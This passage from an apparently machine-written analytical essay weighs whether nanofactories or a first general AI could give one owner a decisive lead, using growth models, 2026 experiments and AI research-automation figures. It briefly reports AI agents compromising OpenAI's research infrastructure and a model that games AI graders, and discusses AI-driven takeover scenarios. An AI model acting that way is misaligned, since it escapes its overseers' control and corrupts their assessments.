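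The claim about designing in advance is the weaker half of this argument. Complicated machines rarely work the first time, and a state could not test its designs until it had an assembler. But with a factory that produced a new prototype every few hours, it would find the faults much faster than an ordinary arms company does.

### From one kilogram to a million tonnes

Drexler's later book *Nanosystems* (1992) described a factory instead of free-moving assemblers and gave figures for its performance. Each device would carry out more than a million operations a second, and a production system could double its capital stock in less than 10,000 seconds, or about 2 hours 47 minutes. If *M*₀ is the starting mass and *τ* the doubling time, the mass after *t* seconds is

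*M*(*t*) = *M*₀ × 2^(*t*/*τ*)

A one-kilogram factory that doubled its mass every 2.8 hours would weigh about a tonne after 28 hours and 1,000 tonnes after 56. After three and a half days it would weigh about a million tonnes, as much as ten large aircraft carriers. A follower who started one day later would have about one four-hundredth as much at every moment, so a very short lead would produce an enormous gap.

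The two figures are at least consistent with each other. Even at a million atoms a second, a single arm would need more than a billion years to build one gram (Chris Phoenix, *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory*, 2003). At that rate, building a kilogram in 10,000 seconds would take about five quadrillion arms. But *Nanomedicine, Volume I* (Freitas, 1999) estimates that an arm with its supports would contain only about eight million atoms, so five quadrillion of them would weigh less than a gram. That leaves nearly all of the kilogram for conveyors, power supply and cooling.

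So the doubling time is plausible if the arms work at a million operations a second. But it is a design estimate, and people who quote it sometimes treat it as a measurement.

### Energy, heat and raw materials

Breaking and making chemical bonds takes energy. Freitas and Merkle assume that a simple assembler loses about one bond's worth of energy for each bond it makes, or about 56 megajoules per kilogram of carbon. They estimate that a bacterium copying itself uses 48. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* (Freitas, 2000), a paper on machines that copy themselves by consuming living things, uses a round figure of 100.

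At 100 megajoules per kilogram, the thirtieth doubling would need an average of 5.4 million megawatts, about one and a half times what all the world's power stations produce. Once the factories were using all the available electricity, they would therefore stop doubling and add the same mass each day. The table shows how long one kilogram would take to become a million tonnes with different supplies of power.

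| Power available | Mass at which doubling slows | Time to a million tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigawatt (one large power station) | 140 tonnes | 3.2 years |
| 100 gigawatts (about a fifth of American electricity) | 14,000 tonnes | two weeks |
| 3,600 gigawatts (all the world's electricity) | 520,000 tonnes | 3.5 days |

A state that already has a large electricity supply would thus gain far more from the first nanofactory than a start-up would.

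The owner could also use the factories to make solar panels. Suppose a panel weighs one kilogram per square metre and produces an average of 50 watts. It would collect enough energy to make another panel in 23 days, so a solar-powered industry might double about every three weeks. Panels ten times lighter would shorten this to about two days. Both times are much slower than Drexler's figure, but an industry that doubles every three weeks would still grow more than 100,000-fold in a year if it had enough land and materials.

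The energy limit depends heavily on efficiency. Freitas and Merkle give 0.1 megajoules per kilogram for a nearly reversible process, one that recovers most of the energy it puts in. At that efficiency, one large power station could power the doubling up to about 140,000 tonnes. No existing way of placing atoms is nearly that efficient.

Nearly all the energy ends up as heat. The whole planet could absorb the heat from the thirtieth doubling, since Freitas puts the sunlight reaching the Earth at more than 10,000 times humanity's energy use in 1998. A single site could not, because the heat would have to be spread over 27,000 square kilometres, nearly the area of Belgium, to be no more intense than average sunshine.

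At much larger masses, heat limits copying worldwide. Freitas, quoted in a mailing-list discussion of the ecophagy paper, considers machines that could copy themselves every 100 seconds. Heat would start to slow them when their total mass reached about 50 million tonnes, and the last 17 doublings would take about seven months instead of half an hour.

Raw materials are cheap but bulky. The Nanofactory Collaboration, a group of researchers who hope to build a nanofactory, lists natural gas, propane and acetylene as the main inputs in *What is a Nanofactory?* Freitas and Merkle put the price of these materials at $0.10 to $0.50 a kilogram, so a million tonnes would cost at most $500 million. But the thirtieth doubling would use about 650,000 tonnes of propane in under three hours, roughly the cargo of 14 of the largest gas tankers. Machines also wear out, and an owner who wants weapons has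 to stop using some factories to make more factories, as Freitas and Merkle point out.

These limits lengthen three and a half days to weeks or months for a large state and years for a small company. But a country that could add a million tonnes of advanced equipment in two weeks would still outproduce every arms industry in history.

### Gubrud's case against a single winner

In *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), Mark Gubrud accepted that nanotechnology would transform war but doubted that one country would win with it. The paper is one of the earliest known to use the phrase "artificial general intelligence". Gubrud saw both general AI and molecular manufacturing as dangers because either could fully automate weapons production.

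He expected a race to begin only when success seemed about five years away, and thought that being early would be very expensive. Suppose a project would cost $64 billion today and general scientific progress halves the cost every two years. A government that pays now finishes four years before one that waits for the price to fall to $16 billion. If the cost halved every six months, as it might with AI doing the research, the same extra $48 billion would buy a lead of only one year. Countries that could never afford a Manhattan Project would then be close behind the leader.

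Gubrud concluded that the winner of an all-out race would have at most a few years to decide whether to impose a world order that prevented any rival from emerging. He thought even this unlikely, because nuclear weapons would deter an attack until nanotechnology was very refined, democratic leaders would hesitate to start an unprovoked war, and the threatened countries would hurry to catch up. He expected several states to get the technology at about the same time.

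He thought the greatest danger was a war between roughly equal powers. When both sides can double their arsenals quickly and cheaply, each has a reason to start building first, and later to strike first. A country that relied on selling its labour or raw materials might lose its export markets and come to depend on whoever controlled the new technology, which would give the leader power over it without fighting.

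But if output doubles every three weeks, a lead of a few years is long. Two years allows about 35 doublings, far more than a leader needs. So Gubrud's conclusion depends on nuclear deterrence and the leader's reluctance to attack, and hardly at all on the lead being short.

### The dispute over feasibility

Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, argued that assemblers could not work. A chemical reaction involves many atoms at once, and he thought there was no room for enough mechanical "fingers" to control them all. He called this the "fat fingers" problem. He also described a "sticky fingers" problem, in which an atom bonded to a tool might not detach at the right place. Drexler replied that his machines would hold a reactive group of atoms by an ordinary chemical bond, rather than grip individual atoms, and bring the group to the right spot, where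 the geometry would favour one reaction over others.

The physicist Richard Jones made a different objection. He favoured starting with soft, biological materials such as DNA and proteins, which already form working molecular machines in water, but he doubted that researchers could get from there to the stiff, diamond-like machinery in Drexler's designs. Drexler blamed slow progress on the lack of agreement that the goal was possible, while Jones thought the science was very difficult.

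Scientific bodies did not settle whether such machines were possible. Britain's Royal Society found no evidence in the scientific literature that they were, but Open Philanthropy notes that its report gave the subject only two pages. The US National Academy of Sciences reviewed Drexler's calculations in 2006 and identified no specific error. It said nobody could reliably predict the speed, error rate or efficiency of such systems, and recommended experiments.

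For years, few people did those experiments. The Nanofactory Collaboration values its members' combined effort at about $0.2 million a year from 2001 to 2007 and $0.8 million a year from 2008 to 2010. Its suggestion that medical nanorobots might be possible "by the 2020s" now looks far too optimistic, though such small budgets give some support to Drexler's explanation of the delay.

### The experiments of 2026

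The most direct tests so far come from CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company, with funding from the Canadian government and the Canadian Bank Note Company. Its researchers reverse the usual arrangement of a scanning microscope, in which a sharp metal needle moves over a flat surface. They instead move a flat silicon chip over tall molecules standing on a surface, and the molecules act as both needles and tools.

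*Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026) describes using such a molecule to place pairs of carbon atoms on silicon at 4 degrees above absolute zero. Each molecule stands on three legs and carries a carbon pair capped with a protective iodine atom. The researchers first remove two hydrogen atoms from the silicon to make a reactive site. They then remove the iodine, line up the molecule with the site and switch off the voltage. They bring the two together in steps of 50 trillionths of a metre, taking an image after each step, until the image shows the carbon pair has moved to the silicon.

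The team placed the first carbon pair in the intended position in 184 of 197 attempts. Adding another pair beside it worked in 71 of 73. The team also placed a pair on top of an existing one, making a chain of four carbon atoms, the longest so far. Their largest pattern was an X of 18 atoms.

The company's other experiment shows how much the design of the tool matters. Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, tried the same tool on bare silicon. It left its carbon behind in only 54 percent of attempts, and in many of the others it pulled out a silicon atom. The researchers then replaced one germanium atom in the tool with carbon and shortened the tool's legs. The new version removed a silicon atom in all 163 attempts, 100 of them at a less extreme 77 degrees above absolute zero. When one operation left a stray atom on the surface, they found and removed it,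 a first, simple case of error correction.

Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, an essay on what this work means for reviving frozen patients, concludes that fat and sticky fingers have turned out to be design problems rather than fundamental barriers. That is fair for these few reactions, since a tool did carry carbon to a chosen place and release it. Jones's doubt about building whole machines still stands. All the experimenters work for a company that wants to sell the technology and treats the data as its property, so no independent group has yet repeated the results.

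*Automated Construction of Artificial Lattice Structures with Designer Electronic States* (Narasimha, Telychko and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI system that operated the microscope at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. The researchers trained it by reinforcement learning, which rewards a program for successful actions. One program found carbon monoxide molecules on a copper surface, and another chose the voltage, current and speed for dragging each one to its target. The system arranged 37 molecules in a regular pattern that made electrons in the copper behave as they do in graphene. According to AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026), this took about 900 attempts over 25 hours. A person still had to repair the microscope's tip.

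The Oak Ridge system slid whole molecules across a surface without bonding them into a solid, so it is evidence about automation more than manufacturing. The table compares all three results with the assumptions in nanofactory designs.

| Work | Operation | Speed of one device | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narasimha and colleagues | Dragging molecules across copper | One attempt per 100 seconds | About 24 attempts per molecule placed |
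| Cowie and colleagues | Adding carbon pairs to prepared silicon | Probably minutes per pair | 3 to 16 percent, depending on the step |
| Blue and colleagues | Removing silicon atoms with the new tool | Probably minutes per atom | None in 163 attempts |
| Drexler's design | Bonding molecules into a solid | More than a million per second | One in a quadrillion, for a stiff arm |

Oak Ridge's microscope is about 100 million times too slow to match Drexler's rate if every attempt is counted, and more than two billion times too slow if only molecules that reached their targets are counted. An arm working at Drexler's rate could place the eight million atoms of a copy of itself in eight seconds, while the same number of placements would take more than 600 years at Oak Ridge's rate of one molecule every 40 minutes.

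Error rates are just as far from what is needed. A process that succeeds 97 percent of the time at each step has a 5 percent chance of getting through 100 steps without a mistake. If each part takes a million steps, no more than about one step in ten million can fail if nine in ten parts are to come out perfect. Succeeding in all 163 attempts doesn't show that the new tool is close to this, because a tool that failed 1 percent of the time would have about a one in five chance of doing as well. Inspecting and repairing each step would allow a higher error rate, but taking images already accounts for much of the time the work takes.

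Self-copying is further off still. A CBN tool releases its carbon pair once, and the researchers then move to a new molecule made by ordinary chemistry. The Nanofactory Collaboration lists four abilities a nanofactory needs: bonding atoms by position, assembling the resulting parts, running millions of assembly lines in parallel, and designing the machinery. The 2026 experiments are early progress on the first of these.

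### Before general AI or after it

Molecular manufacturing now looks very unlikely to arrive before general AI, though in 1986 it was reasonable to think it might. AI systems are disproving conjectures that mathematicians relied on for decades, while the best molecular tools have built a chain of four carbon atoms. Molecular manufacturing could still come first if AI progress stopped for a long time. Otherwise, whoever builds the first nanofactory will probably have general AI to help.

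How much AI would help depends on what is holding the work back. If an AI had chosen perfectly every time, Oak Ridge's system would have needed 37 attempts instead of 900 and finished in about an hour. That is a 24-fold improvement, but only much smaller and faster machines could close the remaining gap of a factor of 100 million. AI could design those machines, simulate their reactions and run thousands of microscopes at once. It could also try Jones's preferred starting point, since AI already designs new proteins. But someone would still have to build each generation of equipment before using it to make the next, so even a very capable AI might need years.

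This weakens the case for nanotechnology as a separate candidate. If only one country has general AI and uses it to develop a nanofactory, the resulting power should be attributed to the AI. A forecaster who counted both as independent routes to power would be counting the same event twice.

Nanotechnology could still decide the outcome if several countries had equally good AI. Suppose two of them start nanofactory projects, and one succeeds 60 days earlier because it has better laboratories or more funding. If its solar-powered factories doubled every three weeks, that country would have about seven times its rival's output by the time the rival succeeded. With the lighter panels, it would have millions of times as much, unless land or materials ran short first.

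A country in that position would find its lead hard to protect. A thief who stole a working one-kilogram nanofactory and its instructions would need only electricity and propane to make more, whereas a stolen AI model still needs a large data centre to run on. Drexler has suggested building nanofactories that can make only a limited range of products, none of them weapons. If they also could not make other nanofactories, a thief could not use a stolen one to make more.

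## The first general AI: how it could put its owner ahead

The British mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would be the last machine people needed to invent. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966) defines it as a machine that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one again. Good called this an intelligence explosion and thought it would "unquestionably" happen. He thought people would keep the benefit as long as the machine was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

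If Good was right, general AI matters more than economic growth, scientific progress or nanotechnology, because its owner could use it to get all three. But "unquestionably" is too strong, because a better machine may also be harder to design. Whether the intelligence explosion happens depends on whether the designer's ability rises faster than the difficulty of the design.

### Copies, labour and self-improvement

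Once a company has trained one general AI, it can run as many copies as it has chips for. A good human researcher can't be copied, and a new one takes about 25 years to raise and educate.

Suppose a company trains its model for 90 days on 30 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. Learning from a token takes about three times as much computation as producing one, so the same chips could produce 90 trillion tokens in 90 days, or a trillion a day. A person who talks for eight hours at 150 words a minute produces about 100,000 tokens, so the chips could produce as many tokens as ten million people talking. The number of useful workers would be far smaller, because chips run less efficiently when producing text than when learning from it, and a model may write a hundred tokens of reasoning for each one it uses. Even if the number were 1,000 times smaller, the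 company would have the equivalent of 10,000 full-time researchers.

The copies could also work in any field. An owner short of chemists could have thousands the next day by giving different instructions to copies already running. This would largely end the shortage of trained engineers, which in Jeffrey Ding's account slowed the spread of earlier technologies.

Copying and versatility would give the owner one large jump in research output. Self-improvement could keep output rising, because some copies can do AI research. If they halve the computation each copy needs, the same chips can run twice as many copies, and all of them can look for the next improvement.

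### When improvement sustains itself

Progress speeds up by itself only if each improvement raises research output by a larger percentage than the rise in work needed to find the next one. Suppose an improvement lets AI researchers do 10 percent more work in the same time. If the next improvement takes 8 percent more work to find, it takes slightly less time than the last. If it takes 12 percent more work, it takes slightly longer, and progress gradually slows.

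Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson quantify this condition in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a 2025 essay for Forethought. They consider what happens once AI does all AI research and the stock of chips stays the same, so only software can improve. The key quantity is *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles.

Doubling software efficiency doubles the AI workforce, but the next doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much work as the last. The time it takes is therefore

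*T*(next) = *T*(last) × 2^(1/*r*) / 2

If *r* is 1.2, the next doubling needs 1.78 times as much work, and a workforce twice as large finishes it in 0.89 of the time. If *r* is 0.7, the next doubling needs 2.69 times as much work and takes that workforce 1.35 times as long. The table assumes the first doubling takes six months.

| | *r* = 1.2 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth doubling | 3.8 months | 6 months | 20 months |
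| Tenth doubling | 2.1 months | 6 months | 7 years |
| All ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) | 3.1 years | 5 years | 27 years |

Eth and Davidson thought past progress in AI software made an *r* above 1 quite plausible. In the same year, Davidson gave estimates from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and about a 60 percent chance that progress would accelerate, at least at first. This range leaves very different outcomes possible, since by the formula above, ten doublings would take 15 months at the top of it and about 9,000 years at the bottom. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* reports estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models that are also above 1 in some cases and below it in others, and warns that the data on research effort and results are very imperfect.

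Fully automating research gives a company a large AI workforce, but an explosion doesn't necessarily follow. Progress can still slow down if ideas become harder to find or if some other input, such as data, runs short. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) corrects Good on this point.

Cunningham and colleagues also offer a newer way to check the threshold, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score of model capability. They calculate that progress sustains itself if each extra point on the index makes AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They roughly estimate that each point has added 9 percent since coding agents arrived. Over ten points, that compounds to a 2.4-fold gain, short of the fourfold gain the threshold requires. The estimate relies on engineers' reports of their own productivity, which people judge badly.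 They also think the figure has risen lately, so being below the threshold in September 2026 is only weak evidence about 2027.

### Yudkowsky and Hanson

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson argued on the blog *Overcoming Bias* about who would benefit from an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky compared it to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in 1942. A chain reaction dies out if each neutron leads to slightly fewer than one new neutron on average, but grows until something stops it if the average is slightly more than one. He thought even a small AI project might cross a similar line and pass every rival within weeks or even hours. His favourite evidence was the human brain, which is only about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and built on much the same plan, yet lets people do things no chimpanzee can.

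Hanson replied that useful intelligence is made up of a vast number of separate pieces of know-how, and that no single project could produce most of them. He thought teams that traded and copied improvements would outgrow a team that worked alone. Farming and industry had each greatly sped up growth, but whole regions shared the gains. Hanson also expected the first human-level machines to be emulations, which are software copies of scanned human brains.

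So far Hanson has been right about how progress is shared. Several companies have advanced within months of each other and borrowed each other's methods. They needed thousands of people and many billions of dollars, far more than the small project Yudkowsky described.

Yudkowsky was right about generality. One trained model can now write programs, prove theorems and draft contracts, while brain emulation remains remote. Anthropic recommends Claude Fable 5.2 for coding and office work, yet it outperformed most AI systems built specially to control robots on a test with a simulated two-armed robot, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Nobody would have expected that result from Hanson's picture of many separate pieces of know-how.

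Yudkowsky and Hanson's main disagreement is still unresolved. Yudkowsky expected one project to pull ahead of the others only after AI could do AI research without people, so a close race before then doesn't prove him wrong. AI now writes most of the code at leading laboratories, but this fits Hanson's view too, since he never denied that people use tools to make better tools.

### How much of the research AI does

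OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the clearest figures from inside a company. Before June 2026, OpenAI's AI agents worked fewer hours in total than its research staff. By mid-August, they worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. The company said it had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

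Hours worked are a poor measure of contribution. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. High-level planning was a tiny part of the agents' output, and people still set the priorities and decided which results to pursue.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a similar division of labour. Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's software in May 2026, and the typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of its research staff, the median estimate was that they produced four times as much with AI as they would without it, and the company thinks that was also somewhat high.

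Claude does best when someone else sets the goal. Anthropic tests each new model by asking it to make the training code for a small AI run faster. In May 2025 the best model averaged a threefold speed-up, and in April 2026 a newer one reached 52-fold. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up.

In another experiment, teams of Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97 percent of the gap between the worst and best expected results, using $18,000 of computing, while two human researchers closed 23 percent in about a week. But people chose the problem and the scoring, and the agents' method didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

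Even a real fourfold rise in staff output would not make AI progress four times as fast. Anthropic estimates that doubling the pace of progress would take about ten times the boost it sees today. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes that and guesses that staff working about five times as fast would be enough. If so, a real fourfold boost would come close to doubling progress, though the essay's title suggests doubt that the boost is real.

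### Choosing what to try

An AI research workforce that needs people to choose its experiments can grow only as fast as those people can keep up. So the most important evidence is about research taste, which is the ability to pick good problems, design good experiments and draw the right conclusions.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well 20 models design and interpret experiments on eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing training data. A separate AI, the same one every time, wrote the code and ran it. At least two human experts attempted each problem under the same rules, and the best human attempt set the standard. The score compares computing time, so a model that needs 20 hours on a chip to reach a result that took the expert 40 hours scores 2.

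Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a margin of error from 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The best score had doubled every three months since December 2025, after doubling every 14 months before that. If the score kept doubling every three months for another year, the best model would need about one thirty-seventh of the expert's computing time.

There are good reasons not to extend the line that far. The quality of the final results, however long they took, doubled only every 14.6 months, and that pace did not speed up. Models' speed at reaching an expert's result is improving much faster than their ability to beat it. The scoring method is usually hidden in real research, and when Jaffe and Sherburn hid it from two models, the models' scores fell by about half.

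They also examined 540 of the models' final entries and found none with a truly new component, but the human experts' entries had none either. The problems may just reward combining known methods carefully, so the test can't show whether people are better at invention.

*TasteVal* also doesn't test how well models choose research problems, and they seem weaker at this. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better and compared their answers with the judgement of experienced researchers. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60 percent of the time. Other researchers would agree about 77 percent of the time, and guessing would give 50 percent. Because the test used only 92 pairs of proposals, the model's true rate could be anywhere from about 50 to 70 percent.

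Models are also worse than experts at telling whether a result is more than chance variation. In the tests by Jaffe and Sherburn, the people who did best first measured how much scores varied from run to run, and later ignored any single gain smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a result held up.

Evidence from real research sessions is more hopeful. Anthropic picked 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, and asked Claude models what to do next. Another Claude model, which could see how each session had ended, judged the answers. It preferred the AI's suggestion to the researcher's in 51 percent of cases for the best model of November 2025, and in 64 percent for one from April 2026. The test favours the models, because Anthropic chose moments when people had done badly. Anthropic still sees large gaps in Claude's judgement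 about which goals to choose, in both engineering and research.

Self-improvement would also depend on one AI judging another's work, and an AI judge might prefer AI work to better work by people. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger thezvi describes a related fault in OpenAI's newest model, which is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, whether or not the user wanted it. If a laboratory let such a model grade its successors, their scores might rise faster than the AI improved.

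### Chips, experiments and institutions

Human researchers spend much of their time waiting for experiments, and so would AI. If a project is half work and half waiting, staff who work four times as fast finish it only 1.6 times as fast, and even infinitely fast staff would finish it only twice as fast.

Better research taste eases this limit, because a researcher who chooses experiments well needs fewer of them. If the staff work four times as fast and need 2.3 times less computing per result, as Opus 5.5 did, the project finishes 2.9 times as fast. That is why Jaffe and Sherburn treat taste as a multiplier on the supply of chips. But each of their problems ran on a single chip, while leading companies test ideas on thousands at once.

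They combine their result with the model by Cunningham and colleagues and find that progress would probably sustain itself in a laboratory where AI directs every experiment and no research money goes to people. If a third of the money still went to people, progress would sustain itself only on optimistic assumptions, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30 percent of spending. Research could therefore speed up only modestly when a laboratory automates most of it, then much more when the laboratory automates the rest.

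Safety problems can also slow a company down. After discovering that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down part of its training system on 20 July 2026. For two weeks, it also paused one kind of training on the latest models it planned to release. In August it restricted the use of its Astra model, and the computing power used for Astra-class training runs fell by 59 percent in a week. But teams moved to other models, offsetting about 85 percent of the drop. A rule that covers one model may therefore do little to slow a company's overall research.

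Companies might also agree to slow down. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants them to do so voluntarily and wants governments to make safety rules mandatory.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the broadest case that institutions will slow AI's effects in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Like Ding, they expect a technology's effects to arrive only as fast as people and organisations can change, which they think will take decades. They also warn that benchmark scores are a poor measure of how useful AI is in real work, since exam questions, for example, differ from what lawyers do each day.

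Their argument is convincing for hospitals, courts and ministries, but less so for AI companies. In about three months, OpenAI's agents went from doing less work than its researchers to doing three times as much. An AI company can reorganise itself around its own product without waiting for a regulator or a customer. Research will probably advance quickly inside a few companies while the rest of the economy changes slowly. The owner of the first general AI might then know far more than its rivals for some time before it had much more money or many more weapons.

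### Forecasts and what they forecast

Anthropic says the length of the software tasks that models can reliably complete now doubles about every four months. In March 2024 its best model managed tasks that take a person four minutes, and two years later a newer one managed 12-hour tasks. If the length keeps doubling every four months, models could complete tasks of about two and a half working weeks by March 2027.

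The heads of AI companies expect general AI soon. In October 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expected it within two to three years. In November DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg put the chance of a "minimal" version before 2028 at about 65 percent. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Like Amodei and Musk, they have investors to persuade, though they also see unreleased models.

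The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has a model in which improvements in research taste alone can set off an explosion. With parameters chosen by Daniel Kokotajlo, this happened in 51 percent of simulations, and the median date for superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the best human minds, was mid-2030. Jaffe and Sherburn replaced the model's assumption about how fast taste improves with their own measurement, which raised the share of simulations with an explosion to 88 percent and moved the median date to late 2028. The extrapolation is naive, as they say, because it assumes that the ability to choose problems improves as fast as the ability to design experiments. Still, the result shows that the dates depend heavily on a quantity that nobody had measured directly before October 2026.

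Forecasts of general AI often differ because forecasters define it differently. Hassabis means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and has suggested testing whether an AI that knew only the science of 1911 could work out general relativity. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, from the newsletter One Useful Thing, sets a lower bar, an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do with a computer. It describes Claude Fable 5.2 as "almost" there by that definition. OpenAI's target, an AI that can do AI research, is narrower still, because such a system could be excellent at that research and hopeless at running a school. It helps to check what each forecaster would accept as proof before comparing their dates.

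### What it means to be first

Depending on the definition, general AI could arrive in 2026 or well into the 2030s. The definition can also change who gets there first. Suppose three companies reach three milestones after the following numbers of months.

| Milestone | Company A | Company B | Company C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches most experts at most computer tasks | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Does all AI research without people | 16 | 12 | 15 |
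| Does most physical work through robots | 31 | 30 | 26 |

Each company reaches one milestone first, so all three could truthfully advertise that they had built the first general AI. The second milestone matters most for a self-reinforcing lead, because Company B's AI can start improving its successors three months before anyone else's. Company A's earlier success brings it customers and publicity, and perhaps the money to catch up.

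The real companies are about as hard to rank. In September 2026, the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic were nearly tied on most tests, according to Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). OpenAI's led by 95 percent to 90 on an abstract reasoning test, and Anthropic's led by 65 percent to 57 on a broad exam of expert knowledge. In November, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 scored highest on one programming test, while Google's Gemini 4 Carbon stayed ahead on a test of office work. On 17 November, IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reported that, by OpenAI's own figures, the company's new model had beaten Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on a test of professional assignments.

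A model's lead can also depend on its effort setting. Fable 5.2 leads the testing firm Artificial Analysis's combined index when it runs at maximum effort, but thezvi points out that at the next setting down it ties with its rivals at 62 points.

Public tests also cover only the models that companies choose to release. A company whose internal model could do all its AI research might keep it private for months, both to stay ahead and because the model was not safe to sell. Its rivals would see only that its products were improving unusually fast. The company itself might not be sure when its AI had reached that point, since an AI that needs help once a day could gradually become one that needs it once a month. The relevant date for judging power is when a company's research would no longer slow down if its human researchers took a week off.

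## How long a lead has to be

A company that used AI to automate all its research three months before its rivals would have three months in which none of them could match it. Whether that is long enough depends on how fast the AI improves and how quickly the company can turn its advantage into control.

The owner could finish before any rival crosses the same threshold. If it needs two months to get far enough ahead and four more to gain control, a seven-month lead is enough and a five-month lead is not. Or it could stay so far ahead that a rival's arrival makes no difference. If capability doubles at a steady rate, the lead this takes is

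lead needed = doubling time × log₂(gap needed)

Suppose a tenfold gap in capability is enough to win. That gap equals a lead of 6.6 years if capability doubles every two years, or 3.3 months if it doubles every month. Faster research opens the gap sooner, but it does much less to speed up building weapons, passing laws or winning over an army.

### Bostrom's argument from speed

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compared the usual lead in a technology race, a few months to a few years, with the time AI would take to go from roughly human level to superintelligence. If that transition takes days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly complete it before a second one begins it. If it takes decades, several projects will probably be going through it at once. If it takes months, either outcome is possible.

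Even if several AI projects are advancing at once, a single one could still win. According to KatjaGrace's summary of Bostrom, if progress accelerates, a project just behind the leader may still be far less capable when the leader finishes. Suppose a project's capability doubles after 12 weeks, again after 6 more, then after 3 and 1.5. After 22.5 weeks, it is 16 times as capable as at the start. A rival on the same schedule that began six weeks later has doubled its capability only once by then.

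Bostrom also thought a project that watched the leader closely would still need months to switch to the leader's approach. One reader in Katja Grace's group asked why a government with the leader's code couldn't simply run it. Another answered that the government might take a while to accept that its own approach was losing, and that the code might not suit its computers. The first reader's objection has become stronger since 2014. A modern AI model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers it learns in training, and a thief with enough of the right chips could run a stolen copy within days.

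### Kokotajlo's case for one winner in a gradual transition

Paul Christiano expected AI to be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, and many people took this to mean that no single project could gain a decisive strategic advantage. In 2019 Kokotajlo accepted Christiano's forecast and still put the chance that one could at 30 percent or more.

Kokotajlo started by rating the military strength of states the way chess players are rated. In chess, a player rated 400 points above an opponent wins about 90 percent of the time. He judged that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest state would have outranked the entire world of 30 years earlier by at least that much. One example is the Germany of 1939 fighting the world of 1910. If a 30-year lead was decisive then, a lead of 3 years would be decisive when change is 10 times as fast, and a lead of 3.6 months when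 it is 100 times as fast.

Thirty years is a rough guess and may be too low. Germany's tanks and aircraft needed fuel and alloys that few refineries or mills of 1910 could have made. In 2001 the United States invaded Afghanistan, where most of the heavy weapons dated from the Soviet war of the 1980s or earlier. US allies took Kabul in about five weeks, and the Taliban retook it 20 years later.

The figure also comes from states that were already large. One reader pointed out that a country with an eighth of world output would have to double three times to match the size of the world economy, while a project that spends a billion dollars a year would have to double about 17 times. Kokotajlo replied that Cortés had started just as small. Cortés, however, found tens of thousands of allies in Mexico.

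Kokotajlo also misapplied his own conversion. He imagined a leader whose one-year lead had shrunk to six months, and called this the equivalent of 15 to 150 years in the industrial era. If change is 10 to 100 times as fast as it was then, six months equals 5 to 50 years. It reaches 30 years only if change is at least 60 times as fast.

### Secrecy and trade

The rest of the world will probably always do more research than any one project. Kokotajlo argued that a project could stay ahead anyway, because it can use everything that others publish as well as its own secrets. Suppose the world publishes 1,000 useful ideas a year. The leader finds another 100 and hides them, and its closest rival finds and hides 80. After a year the leader can use 1,100 ideas and the rival 1,080, so the leader has the most to work with even though the rest of the world found ten times as many ideas as it did.

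He expected leaks and spying to speed up much less than research, since people and institutions would stay much the same. If a secret takes 18 months to leak, its owner gets 18 months of progress from it at the old pace, or 15 years' worth if research moves ten times faster. His expectation about leaks and spying was easier to believe in 2019. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in 2026 the AI model GLM 5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the updates.

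Christiano objected that the model leaves out trade. Companies routinely pay to use each other's private discoveries, and they earn the money by selling their own. A project that sold nothing would have less to spend on chips and other people's technology, so it would fall behind the projects that traded. Katja Grace gives the example of a lone inventor of writing, who probably should not have kept it secret in the hope of seizing power.

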